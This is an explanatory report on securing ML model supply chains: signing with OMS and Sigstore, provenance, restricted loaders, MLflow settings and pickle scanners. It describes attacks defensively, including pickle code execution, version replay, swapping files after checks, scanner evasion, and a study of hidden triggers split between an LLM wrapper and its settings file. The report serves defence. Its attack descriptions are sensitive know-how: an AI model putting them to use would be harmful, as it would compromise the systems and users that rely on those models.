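Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers a whole model folder. For version 7, the bank's release job would create it like this:

1. The job computes a SHA-256 digest of each file. It reads the files as plain bytes and never loads the model, so no code in model.pkl can run.
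2. It lists every file name and digest in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce exactly the same text.
4. It signs that text.
5. It saves the manifest and the signature together in one new file, model.sig, and leaves the three model files untouched.

When a serving pod has downloaded the folder, it works in the other direction:

1. The pod checks that the signature matches the manifest.
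2. It checks that the signer is one the bank accepts.
3. It computes the digests of the downloaded files again and compares them with the manifest.
4. It looks for missing and extra files.

The table shows the comparison on Wednesday, with made-up digests cut to four characters.

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| MLmodel | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| model.pkl | 9c07 | e418 |
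| requirements.txt | b52e | b52e |

The second row doesn't match, so the pod doesn't load the model. The attacker could write e418 into the manifest, but then the signature wouldn't match it, and the attacker can't make a new signature without the bank's signing key.

The manifest is the set *M* = {(*n*₁, *H*(*f*₁)), (*n*₂, *H*(*f*₂)), (*n*₃, *H*(*f*₃))}, where *n* is a file's name, *f* its contents and *H* the function that computes digests. The pod accepts a folder only if the signature on *M* is valid, the signer is on the bank's list, and the set of names and digests computed from the folder equals *M*. This equality rules out changed, missing and extra files.

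*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains why one signature should cover the whole list. If the bank signed each file separately, every pod would have to fetch and check several signatures, and a folder could end up with files from different versions. An attacker could probably exploit that by combining version 7's MLmodel with version 5's model.pkl, since both would have genuine signatures. CoSAI also suggests computing one root digest over the whole manifest. Other records, such as a deployment configuration, can then use this short value to refer to the folder's exact contents.

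### Long-lived keys and short-lived identities

OMS accepts several kinds of signing key, and the choice determines what an attacker has to steal. The simplest option is a bare key pair, where the release job holds the private key and each serving pod checks signatures with the public key. A certificate names the release job as the key's owner, and a certificate authority, which can be the bank's own, vouches for this.

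With either option, the private key usually stays valid for a long time. An attacker who copies it once can sign malicious models on any computer until the bank stops trusting the key. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds incident, a compromise of widely used network software, as an example of this risk.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for a training workflow, and the bank's release job could follow the same steps:

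1. The job gets a token through OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard in which a provider such as GitHub or Google vouches for a person or an automated job.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority accepts the token and issues a certificate bound to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The job signs the manifest.
4. The signature and the certificate go into a transparency log, a record in which anyone can look up past signatures.
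5. The job stores the certificate and proof of the log entry with the model. Pods can use them to check the signature long after the certificate expires.

The pod's policy then names an identity and the provider that vouched for it. IBM, for instance, tells users of its Granite models to check for the signer granite.preview@ibm.com. The bank could accept only the identity of one automated workflow, so an attacker who stole an engineer's email account couldn't sign models with it. The policy must also name the provider because a less careful one might let an attacker register the same name.

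Google recommends Sigstore as the default because most developers don't want to manage keys or replace them after a leak. But an attacker who controls the release job can request a certificate in the job's name, so the bank has to protect the job and its login instead of a key. The log would record a signature that nobody at the bank intended to make, but it wouldn't block the signature, and somebody has to monitor the log to notice it. A bank that doesn't want to publish its signing activity can run a private Sigstore instance, which OMS also supports.

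### Seven attacks on a signed model

A valid signature proves only that someone signed a particular list of files. The bank's policy specifies which signers, files and versions are acceptable. The table applies this to seven attacks on fraud-scorer.

| Attack | Does a signature check stop it? | Policy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace model.pkl after signing | Yes | Every file must match the manifest |
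| Register an unsigned version 8 and move the alias to it | Yes, if the pod insists on a signature | A missing signature counts as a failure |
| Sign version 8 with the attacker's own account | Yes, if the policy names the signer | Accept one identity from one provider |
| Put the signed version 5 back | No | Fix the expected digest or the lowest acceptable version |
| Change or add a file outside the signed set | No | Sign everything the loader reads and reject extra files |
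| Change a file after the check but before loading | No | Protect the checked copy and load exactly those bytes |
| Take over the training or signing job | No | Separate the jobs and require evidence of how each model was made |

Dhekne tested several of these cases on Modelstamp, which uses a secret shared between producer and verifier instead of OMS signatures. Modelstamp rejected four of eight attacks: a changed model, an edited digest, a signed model replaced by an unsigned one, and a replacement made with an untrusted key. It accepted the other four: a model replaced along with its unsigned manifest, descriptive details edited in an unsigned manifest, a forgery by someone who held the shared secret, and an old signed model put back in place.

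Dhekne predicted all eight results from the design, so they show the limits of the protection and can't be used as a detection rate. They also confirm that the verifier's policy matters as much as the cryptography. Modelstamp rejected the unsigned replacement because the verifier was set to require a signature.

The rule about identity is just as important with Sigstore, because anyone with an account at a supported provider can get a certificate. An attacker could sign a malicious version 8 with a throwaway account, and a pod that checked only whether the signature was valid would load the model.

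#### An older signed version

If an attacker moves "production" back to version 5, every check passes because the bank signed those files. Dhekne lists several protections against such replays: a trusted record of the current version, a counter that can only go up, timestamps from a trusted authority, or an outside transparency log. A log entry can show when the bank signed version 5, but a pod will still accept the old signature unless its policy sets a limit.

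The simplest remedy for the bank is to keep the approved version's root digest in the deployment configuration, which version 5 wouldn't match.

Checking the expected digest also stops an attacker from replacing one signed model with another. The bank's release job probably signs other models too, such as one that scores loan applications. An attacker could replace fraud-scorer with that model's folder and signature. The signer would be correct and the files would match their signed digests, so a policy that checked only those two things would accept the loan model as fraud-scorer.

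#### Files outside the signed set

Many teams sign a model's weights but forget the smaller files around them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tested what an attacker can do with those files. Applications built on language models usually have a wrapper, which is code that prepares each prompt and formats the model's answer. The wrapper reads its options from a settings file. In the experiments, the attacker changed only the wrapper and its settings file.

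The wrapper contained a hidden marker, and the settings file contained values computed from the marker and the wrapper. The wrapper checked these values and, when they matched, altered the model's answer, for example by adding a harmless banner. Splitting the trigger between two files makes it harder to spot because neither file looks suspicious by itself.

Across the five models in the main comparison, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence. With signatures on the weights but not on the wrapper or settings, it still appeared in 75% to 82% of cases.

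Partial signing didn't cause this fall, because the signatures didn't cover either of the altered files and the trigger fired every time its conditions held. Arif and colleagues attribute success rates below 100% to how the tests displayed, parsed or filtered the output. A team that signs only its weights should expect no protection against this attack.

Ordinary quality tests wouldn't reveal it either. With the altered wrapper, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.8% in classifying film reviews and from 79.9% to 79.3% on a science quiz, so someone comparing scores before promotion would have little reason to object.

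Arif and colleagues state that a signature over the whole bundle blocks the attack "by construction", which is a logical argument rather than a measured result. The argument holds if a trusted publisher signed the clean bundle. In their scenario, the attacker may publish the altered bundle as a new project and could sign it too, so the user's policy must name the trusted publisher.

Signing only model.pkl would leave fraud-scorer open to code execution. The attack in HiddenLayer's 2026 advisory edits the MLmodel file and adds a Python file, and the signature wouldn't detect either change.

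Excluding files from the signature check needs care. IBM tells users to make sure they haven't added, removed or modified any files before they verify a Granite model, but its command skips Git's own folder and one Git settings file. Skipping files is reasonable if the loader never reads them. But if the bank skipped a folder of helper code because developers changed it often, an attacker could put a malicious module there.

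A team can also check only part of a signed folder, which saves time on large models. CoSAI gives the example of a hub that offers the same model in both safetensors and pickle, where a user needs only one of them. The pod should delete the unchecked files before loading the model. Otherwise an attacker might change the unchecked pickle file and find a way to make the loader use it.

#### A change between checking and loading

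In the attack on a shared temporary directory, a contractor replaces model.pkl after the training job downloads it. If the job checks the signature only right after the download, the contractor can swap the file once the check passes. CoSAI recommends checking right after the download and, ideally, again just before the program loads the model from disk.

The second check shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because the program still reads the file once to compute the digest and again to load it. The contractor could replace the file between the two reads. The bank can prevent this by making sure that no other account can write to the directory. The program could also read the file into memory once, then check and load that copy.

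*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes the same gap at a later stage. The main processor checks a model and then sends it to the graphics processor (GPU), which runs it. An attacker with access to GPU memory or to the connection between the two processors could change the weights after the check. This requires far deeper access than an ordinary account on a shared cluster provides, so the temporary directory is the more urgent problem for the bank.

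#### A compromised training or signing job

Google says its guarantee assumes the training infrastructure "is trustworthy and not compromised". If an attacker's code is running in the bank's nightly training job, it can add itself to version 8 before signing. The release job then signs the poisoned files, and they pass every later check because they match what the bank signed.

Signing a model earlier gives attackers less time to tamper with it. CoSAI advises producers to sign a model at the end of training and again when they publish it, because an insider could change it between those two steps. Comparing the two signed manifests would expose such a change, but not code that was already in the model when training finished.

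The bank also has to protect the signing job from the models it signs. Evaluating a model requires loading it, while signing only involves reading its bytes. If one job does both, malicious code in version 8 will run with access to the private key or the right to request a Sigstore certificate. The attacker could then get valid signatures for other models. A separate signing job that never loads a model removes this danger, but it would still sign a poisoned version 8 that had passed its tests.

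Recovery depends on the signing method. If a long-lived key is stolen, the bank must distribute a new public key to every pod and re-sign all its good versions. With Sigstore, the bank can search the log for everything the compromised job signed and work out which models to withdraw.

### How long does hashing take?

A program must read every byte of a model to compute its digest. Dhekne measured a speed of about 307 mebibytes per second on an ordinary processor, or 3.3 seconds for a one-gibibyte file. A 10-mebibyte file took 0.03 seconds.

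At the same speed, computing the digest of a 140-gigabyte language model would take about seven minutes. Kliukovkin found that doing this during the download eliminates nearly all of the added wait. A second check immediately before loading can't overlap with the download, and two papers from October 2025 propose moving that work to the GPU.

*Sentry* divides a model's weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and computes the digests of many blocks at once. It then combines the digests in pairs until one remains. For the largest model tested, GPT2-XL with 1.6 billion parameters, an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds. The table gives the speedups over an ordinary processor.

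| Test in *Sentry* | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Fastest GPU method, all models and digest functions | 11 to 269 times |
| SHA-256 only, all GPU methods, main test GPU | 1.1 to 30 times |
| SHA-256 on GPT2-XL, fastest method, A100 data-centre GPU | 52 times |

The figure of 269 is for the digest function SHA-3, but most model signatures use SHA-256. The GPU has less of an advantage with SHA-256 because modern processors have special instructions for it. *Sentry* also combines the digests of blocks, which gives a different result from an ordinary SHA-256 digest of a file, so the signer and the verifier would both have to use its method.

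A more serious limitation is that *Sentry* computes its digests from the table of weights after PyTorch has rebuilt it and moved it to the GPU. If those weights came from a pickle file under unrestricted loading, any malicious code in the file would have run before the check began. The method is useful for detecting altered weights, but to keep an attacker's code from running, the bank needs to check the files themselves before loading them.

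Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs estimate that an ordinary processor needs several minutes for a 100-gigabyte model and that a GPU would need seconds. They describe their code in detail but give no measured times to support the GPU estimate. Their estimates for ordinary processors are also inconsistent. They estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which is about a minute or less per 100 gigabytes. *Sentry* is therefore much better evidence of what a GPU can save, though some language models have hundreds of times as many parameters as the largest model it tested.

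### The Sigstore model validation operator

OMS supplies the commands for signing and checking but leaves it to each team to run them. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that runs the check automatically whenever certain pods start:

1. The team creates a validation record containing the location of the model and its signature, the signing method and the expected signer.
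2. It puts a particular label on the pods that need the check.
3. When Kubernetes receives a request for a labelled pod, the operator adds a small container that must finish before the model server can start.
4. That container checks the model. If the check fails, it exits with an error and the model server never starts.

This would have stopped Tuesday's file before the loader opened it. But Sigstore launched the operator as an early proof of concept, with several limits that matter to the bank.

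| Limit at launch | Effect on the bank |
|---|---|
| Alpha software under rapid development | An update may change how the check behaves |
| Checks only pods that carry the label when Kubernetes creates them | A deployment without the label loads its model unchecked, and adding the label later has no effect on existing pods |
| Checks only models on mounted volumes | It doesn't cover files that KServe's storage initializer downloads from a bucket |
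| One validation record per namespace (a named section of a cluster) | Two services with different models or signers need separate namespaces |

At least two of these limits seem to have remained in July 2026, when Kliukovkin described an add-on, apparently this operator, that checked only labelled pods and worked separately from KServe's download code. It is unclear whether the project has removed the other two, so a team should test the release it plans to use. At launch, the developers planned to support models packaged as container images, reject bad models at admission and let an organisation set one policy for many teams.

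Because the label is voluntary, anyone who can edit the deployment can remove it. The bank could close this gap with a separate Kubernetes rule that rejects unlabelled pods in the production namespace. It would also have to restrict who can edit the validation record, because an attacker could otherwise change the expected signer to their own account.

Mounted volumes create a further problem if the files on them can change. Sigstore allows a team to mount a storage bucket as a folder. The checking container and the model server then read model.pkl from the bucket separately, so an attacker with write access could replace the file after the check and before the server loads it. If the server's container later restarts in the same pod, Kubernetes won't repeat the check, and the server may load a file that somebody changed days after the check. Copying the files into the pod's own storage before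 the check, and giving the server read-only access to that copy, would avoid both problems.

### What provenance attestations add

The bank can use the signature on version 8 to check who approved the files, but not where they came from. A provenance attestation records their origin. CoSAI describes its general form as a signed statement from a named party that a certain process made model X from certain inputs. The statement identifies the model by its digest, so an attacker can't attach it to a different file.

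For version 8, the attestation might record the exact version of the training code, a digest of the payment data, the container image in which training ran and the starting model (version 7). The bank could use this record in two ways.

Checking a model's attestation, which records how the model was made, could block a bad model even if its signature is valid. In one of Hawkins's scenarios, an attacker edits the training project in the company's code repository, and the training automation runs the new code. The release job might well sign the resulting model. An accurate attestation would identify the attacker's version of the code, and a rule that accepted only reviewed code would block the model.

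The record would also help after an attack. If the bank discovered that version 7 was poisoned, it could search the attestations for every model trained from that version. The search would find version 8 and any model that another team had built from fraud-scorer without telling anyone.

Whether the record can be trusted depends on who writes it. A compromised training job that writes its own attestation can list reviewed code and clean data while using neither, and the signature would still be valid. The bank gets better evidence if the platform that starts the job writes and signs the record, since the attacker must then compromise both the job and the platform. CoSAI leaves each user to decide which parties to trust, and to stop trusting a party that has signed a false claim.

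Tools for provenance attestations were less mature than those for plain signatures. In September 2025, CoSAI described support for these attestations in the OMS library as a goal for future releases.

#### An attestation-aware promotion gate

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a checkpoint that uses such records to decide whether a model may enter a trusted environment. Their March 2026 proposal asks for two sets of claims, both tied to the model's digest:

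- Training claims cover the data, code, software packages, settings and hardware behind the model, along with the start and end times of the run.
- Release claims cover the file format, whether the model includes its own code, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions the model needs when it runs.

The gate checks signatures and provenance where they exist, scans the files and applies the organisation's rules. It then allows the model, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to review, and records the reasons. Quarantine matters because Tan and colleagues don't assume that every model will come with trustworthy provenance.

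In one example, a model from a public hub has no identified signer and uses a format that can run code on loading. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. If the organisation has a sandbox (an isolated place to run suspicious software), it can load the model there. If the model then opens unexpected network connections or starts new processes, the gate would block it instead of keeping it in quarantine.

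Tan and colleagues have not evaluated the gate. In their four-page position paper, they plan to test it with compromised software packages, malicious hub models and models with hidden backdoors. They will measure the delay for each model, false alarms on clean models and how often reviewers can learn from a quarantine record what to fix. They will also report coverage, the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. Coverage will mean little without the false alarm rate, because a gate that quarantined every model would have perfect coverage.

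The gate also runs only at promotion, before the model reaches production storage or a serving pod. If version 7 passed on Monday, the gate would miss Tuesday's swap. To catch it, the bank would still need its pods to compare the files with the approved digest each time they load the model.

Some of the gate's rules don't depend on signatures or provenance. For example, an organisation can set the gate to refuse any format that can run code during loading. That rule would make the gate reject even the bank's own untampered fraud-scorer, because model.pkl is a pickle.

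## Can safer formats and loader settings prevent code execution?

A team can keep a tampered model file from running code in two ways. It can store the model in a format that cannot express code, so an attacker can change only the model's numbers. Or it can keep a more flexible format and use a loader that blocks any code the team hasn't explicitly allowed. With the second approach, the attacker's code is still in the file, so safety depends on the loader blocking it every time someone loads the model.

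XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, shows why some formats don't need to store code. Its models all have the same basic structure, so the library already contains the code to run them and the file only needs to store the trees. According to Digregorio and colleagues, XGBoost's JSON format saves no executable code. But it leaves out some training settings, and the library's documentation recommends pickle to teams that need to keep them.

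Fraud-scorer is a scikit-learn model, for which the closest equivalent is ONNX, a format that reduces a model to a graph of predefined mathematical operations. The scikit-learn documentation calls ONNX its "most secure solution". But many types of scikit-learn model can't be converted, and conversion doesn't preserve the original Python object. ONNX suits serving much better than further training, so the bank could probably serve fraud-scorer from an ONNX file but would need another copy for the nightly job that starts from version 7.

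Teams that can't accept these limits have to rely on a loader that refuses code.

### skops: a list of trusted types

The skops library rebuilds only objects whose types are on a trusted list. The list covers most of scikit-learn by default, and the user has to review and approve any other types. Before version 0.10, users could skip the review with an option that trusted everything. The developers removed that option, but users can still approve all the remaining types without reading the list, which the developers warn against.

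Two skops flaws, fixed in version 0.12.0, could mislead even a careful reviewer. In one, skops could show the name of Python's integer type for approval while its loader reached a function that runs code. Digregorio and colleagues also found a third flaw, in the part of skops that writes a model's documentation page. If a model file wasn't a valid ZIP archive, whatever its extension, this part silently opened it with joblib, which uses pickle. Since version 0.13.0, the user has to allow pickle explicitly.

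Skops can't save custom Python functions, and its developers don't audit the other libraries whose models it supports. If fraud-scorer uses only standard scikit-learn parts, the bank could probably switch without trouble. However, the skops command that converts a pickle has to load the file first, so converting Tuesday's model.pkl would run the attacker's code.

MLflow users supply any extra trusted types when they save a model, so MLflow probably stores the list with the model. If it does, an attacker who can write to the model's folder could add types to the list.

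### PyTorch: restricted pickle and exported graphs

PyTorch's weights-only mode accepts mainly the functions needed to rebuild tables of numbers. As with safetensors, the code for the model's structure has to come from another source, which the team has to trust.

Users can add functions to the list but must judge for themselves which are safe. In the popular repositories that Kellas and colleagues surveyed, the models that failed to load used 36 functions that were not on the list, many from major libraries such as NumPy. The 219 repositories with such a model had 79.6 million downloads in one month, which helps explain why library developers face pressure to turn the restriction off.

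The restricted loader can also have bugs. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in weights-only mode that let a crafted file corrupt memory, which could lead to code execution. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) dates the public record to 27 January 2026, more than a year after weights-only mode became the default. A tighter list of allowed functions might not have helped, because the flaw was in the loader itself.

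PyTorch's newer pt2 format stores a graph of the model's operations instead of its Python objects. MLflow offers it as a pickle-free option, with several restrictions:

- The user must supply an example input when saving, and the exported model accepts only tensors (tables of numbers).
- Models in PyTorch's older ScriptModule form don't work.
- A model saved on one graphics processor must load on the same numbered processor, so a team can't save it there and serve it from an ordinary one.

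PyTorch opens parts of a pt2 file with unrestricted pickle. If a team has set MLflow to refuse model code, MLflow therefore checks those parts with PyTorch's restricted loader first. It runs this check only with PyTorch 2.10 or later, and refuses the model on older versions.

### PickleBall: a list for each library

A single list of approved functions is bound to be too short for some libraries. PickleBall, the system that Kellas and colleagues built, works out a separate list from each library's source code. It starts with the class of model that the library is supposed to load and proceeds as follows:

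1. If the class has its own function for restoring saved objects, PickleBall allows files to import and call that function. It then examines the types of the function's arguments.
2. Otherwise, it allows files to import the class, and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes.
3. It repeats this for every class it discovers until there are none left.

PickleBall's policy for a library contains one list of names a model file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. PickleBall writes both lists without using the model file, and the program that loads the model chooses which library's policy applies, so an attacker can't gain more permissions by editing the file.

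Source code analysis can miss attributes that Python programs add to an object while they run. When a file imports something outside the allowed list, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. Many models load successfully this way because the missing item is often a leftover record of training.

Kellas and colleagues tested 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. They counted a harmless model as loaded only if it also gave the same output as under ordinary pickle.

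| | PyTorch weights-only | PickleBall |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious models blocked | 84 of 84 | 84 of 84 |
| Harmless models loaded | 157 of 252 (62.3%) | 201 of 252 (79.8%) |
| sentence_transformers (text) | 76 of 76 | 76 of 76 |
| flair (text) | 0 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 0 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 0 of 51 | 15 of 51 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

PickleBall's advantage comes entirely from four libraries, the three in the table and YOLOv5, whose models the weights-only mode couldn't load at all. PickleBall still blocked most of the YOLO models, many because they referred to the same parts by inconsistent names. It also blocked two MeloTTS models that opened a second pickle file while running. The overall figure of 79.8% is therefore a poor guide for any particular team, because its models may nearly all load or nearly all fail.

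PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models in the test, but none was designed to defeat it. Other researchers' scanners had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues built the other two to evade scanners. An attacker who knew PickleBall's policy for a model could try to combine the permitted functions into something harmful. Some policies permit more functions than the models need. The sentence_transformers models needed to call only two, but their policy allowed 61. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack and left open whether one is possible.

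PickleBall adds little delay. It took a median of 14 seconds to generate a library's policy, which it needs to do only when the library changes, and loading took a median of 1.75% longer than with an unrestricted Python version of pickle. But Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis worked. Scikit-learn wasn't among the 16, so the bank itself would have to test PickleBall with fraud-scorer.

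### Settings called "safe"

Keras's safe mode shows how an allowlist can fail even after repairs. After Digregorio and colleagues got around the first list of trusted modules, the developers changed safe mode to accept only the kinds of object that Keras is designed to save, and blocked several of Keras's internal functions by name. Google's security team told the researchers that a truly safe mode wasn't really possible in Python, because "models are code".

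Users may not see it that way. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them the study was about security. Participants rated how comfortable they were loading a shared model on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Setting | Average comfort | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
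| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Keras's safe mode reassured people more than PyTorch's weights-only mode, although weights-only mode accepts much less. The name may be part of the reason, and participants may also have disliked having to supply the model's code separately, as weights-only mode requires. The sample is small and was recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the exact numbers matter less than the size of the Keras effect. Nearly half the participants were unworried even about PyTorch's unrestricted mode, in which a file can run any code.

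A corrected loader setting protects only users who install a release that includes it. After Keras released its first fix in version 3.9, several 2.x versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most 3.x releases.

### MLflow's first setting and its gaps

MLflow supports each machine learning library through a separate piece of code called a flavor. Each flavor has its own loading function, so any rule about code has to apply across all of them. After the early advisories about pickle, MLflow added the setting MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION. Setting it to false was supposed to make MLflow refuse every pickled model.

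Each MLflow flavor had to check the setting itself, and some didn't. *mlflow statsmodels flavor MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION bypass RCE*, from the security company SecureLayer7, describes this flaw in the flavor for statsmodels, a library for statistical models. The scikit-learn flavor checked the setting before opening a pickle, but the statsmodels flavor passed the file to a statsmodels function that opened it with pickle without checking. A malicious model could therefore run its code even when the team had turned pickle off. Version 3.15.0 added the missing check. *WS-2026-0057* (2026), an entry in the security company Mend.io's vulnerability database, made the flaw public on 1 September 2026.

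The gap also affected teams with no statsmodels models, because the MLmodel file determines which flavor loads the rest of the folder. At the bank, an attacker with write access to version 7's folder could relabel the model as a statsmodels model, and the scikit-learn flavor's check would never run. The attack would presumably work only if statsmodels was installed on the server.

More corrections followed, according to Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the project's announcements.

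| MLflow version | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| 3.15.0 | The statsmodels flavor opened pickles without consulting the setting |
| 3.17.0, 7 October 2026 | The flavor for Paddle, a deep learning library, also lacked the check |
| 3.17.0, 7 October 2026 | MLflow didn't examine the pickled parts of pt2 files |
| 3.18.0, 4 November 2026 | The PyTorch flavor imported a module named in the model's files before it ran the check |

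The order of events in the last row matters because importing a module runs the statements in it. If an attacker had placed a harmful module where Python could find it, MLflow could have run that module before correctly refusing the model.

Before these releases, setting the variable to false turned pickle off only in the flavors whose developers had remembered to add the check, though a team that set it had good reason to think it worked everywhere. Even a complete check wouldn't have stopped the PyFunc attack that HiddenLayer published in September, because that attack uses an ordinary Python file and no pickle.

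### The broader setting in MLflow 3.18.0

Version 3.18.0, the newest release on MLflow's release page, added a setting that covers pickle and other kinds of code. If a team sets MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION to false, MLflow refuses any model that would run code of its own. The table compares what happens when a team sets either this setting or the older one to false.

| Model and how it loads | Older setting | Broader setting |
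|---|---|---|
| Pickle or cloudpickle | Refused | Refused |
| skops, through the scikit-learn flavor | Loads | Loads |
| Any model through PyFunc | Loads unless it uses pickle | Refused |
| Model with a packaged directory of Python code | Loads | Refused |
| Models From Code | Loads | Refused |
| Transformers model with custom code | Loads | Refused |
| LlamaIndex model whose settings name objects to construct | Loads | Refused |

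The broader setting also rejects models stored in a directory where Python looks for modules, such as the program's current directory. Otherwise, MLflow could import a file from the model's folder instead of the intended module, which is stored elsewhere.

The restriction in the PyFunc row will cause teams the most trouble. Every PyFunc model names the Python module that loads it, so MLflow refuses to load any of them, even if the module is harmless. Teams therefore can't use MLflow's serving command, `mlflow models serve`, or its method for running models on Spark, a system for processing large datasets. They have to call a specific flavor's loading function instead.

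At the bank, where the payment service loads fraud-scorer through PyFunc, the engineers would have to save a new version in skops format and change the server to call the scikit-learn loading function directly. The server, rather than the MLmodel file, would then determine which flavor to use. If an attacker relabelled the model or switched its format back to pickle, loading it would produce an error instead of running the attacker's code, though the attacker could still change the weights.

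Some uses have no pickle-free option. SHAP explainers, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, use pickle, so the bank couldn't load one under the broader setting. The setting also makes saving models harder. MLflow loads a model as it saves it to work out which software packages the model needs. If the setting blocks that step, MLflow logs a warning and records only a default list, so a model that needs other packages could fail in production. Teams can avoid this by listing the packages themselves.

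These costs help explain why MLflow still allows model code by default, though its stated reason is backward compatibility. Upgrading to 3.18.0 therefore adds no protection by itself. This is also true for teams that had already set the older variable to false, because it still applies only to pickle. Earlier versions don't have the new variable, so setting it there would presumably have no effect and produce no warning.

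MLflow also plans to make pickle-free formats the default for saving models. A notice in its documentation places this change in a future release, but another passage describes skops as already the default for scikit-learn. A new default for saving doesn't restrict what MLflow will load, so an attacker can still write a pickle, and an MLflow server with default settings will load it.

### The Databricks exemption

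Most of these checks don't apply on Databricks, the commercial platform from the company that created MLflow. In Databricks Runtime, where customers run notebooks and jobs, and in Databricks Model Serving, pickled models, PyFunc models and models with packaged code load regardless of how the two variables are set. MLflow still blocks pickled material used in evaluating models if either variable is false.

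MLflow's reason is that Databricks keeps models in a managed artifact store that prevents unauthorized changes. If nobody can alter a model after a trusted colleague saves it, any code in it is the colleague's own. Refusing to load the model would then do little to stop an outsider, and it would break working services, because many customers use PyFunc to deploy their own code.

The argument holds for an attack like Tuesday's, in which someone overwrites version 7's model.pkl without permission. But it depends on every model reaching the loader exactly as an honest, authorized person saved it, and that condition can fail in several ways.

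An attacker may have permission to save models. If the bank ran on Databricks and an intruder took over the nightly training job, the intruder could register a poisoned version 8 through the normal process. The store would then protect the poisoned file from tampering, just as it protects the other files.

The files can also change after they leave the store. Before MLflow 3.11.0, other users of a machine could alter a downloaded model in a shared temporary directory. *CVE-2026-4137*, a page on the flaw by the security company Rapid7, identifies Databricks as especially exposed because shared network drives are enabled there by default. Protecting the store would not have prevented this tampering, so it was not a good reason to skip the check.

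According to MLflow's documentation, the exemption depends on where the program runs, not on where the model files came from. A data scientist who copies a model from a public hub into a Databricks notebook and loads it with MLflow would apparently get the same exemption as a colleague loading a registered version, even though the copied model was never in the managed store.

A company that runs its own MLflow server has even less reason to assume that its files are intact. Until version 3.10.0, the multipart upload flaw let users overwrite one another's models, according to Averlon's summary, *CVE-2026-2651*. Such a company can at least turn on the broader setting. A Databricks customer who wants to refuse pickled models can't rely on either variable, and would have to reject them before anyone loads them, for example at registration.

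## Can scanning detect a poisoned model?

Scanning can detect some poisoned models. If Tuesday's attacker put an ordinary system command in version 7's model.pkl, most scanners would probably flag it. But identifying harmful code is harder than using a digest to check whether a file has changed. In tests from 2025 and 2026, scanners missed many malicious files, gave no verdict on others and flagged large numbers of harmless ones.

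### How a static scanner works

A static scanner examines a model file without loading it, so the code in the file doesn't run. For a pickle file, it works roughly like this:

1. It finds the pickle data, which may be inside an archive or compressed.
2. It turns the data into a readable list of instructions, usually with Python's own disassembler (a program that lists instructions without carrying them out).
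3. It collects the names of the functions and classes that the instructions would import.
4. It compares those names with its lists and reports any that look dangerous.

A scanner can use a denylist of forbidden functions, such as those that run system commands, or an allowlist of permitted functions, with any other name triggering an alert. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, relies mainly on a denylist. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two.

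*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes the drawbacks of denylists, allowlists and scanners that combine them. Many ordinary library functions call a forbidden function internally, so a denylist that omits them can miss an attack. An allowlist flags some harmless models because no single list suits every library, which is also why restricted loaders reject them. A combined scanner reports unknown functions and leaves the user to judge them, but users may stop reading the warnings if many are false alarms.

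### Why scanners miss harmful files

#### Incomplete lists

Liu and colleagues searched Python's built-in libraries and three common data libraries for functions that could replace forbidden ones. They used program analysis to find candidates and a language model to write test attacks, then checked the results by hand. They found 133 usable functions and put each one in a plain pickle file. Of the four scanners they tested, Protect AI's online scanner did best but missed 89% of the files, and the other three missed nearly all of them.

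PickleScan's developers have been closing such gaps one at a time. According to JFrog's *PickleScan Unsafe Globals Check Bypass via Submodule Imports* (2025), the scanner recognised some dangerous packages by their exact names but missed modules inside them until version 0.0.31. AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* describes another denylist gap, which version 1.0.4 closed.

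*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) retested 57 of the functions from the 2025 study. PickleScan caught seven, ModelScan none and Fickling all 57. But Fickling also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models in the same paper, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it can tell an attack from a harmless model. The paper also shows that an allowlist can fail if an attacker changes the code behind a permitted name.

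#### A scanner that reads the file differently from the loader

A complete list of dangerous functions doesn't help if the scanner never reaches the harmful instructions. Liu and colleagues found 22 routes by which the loaders in five machine learning libraries could reach pickle data, many of them through archives or compression. They put the same easily recognised attack in a test file for each route, so the choice of function couldn't explain a miss. All four scanners missed 19 of the 22.

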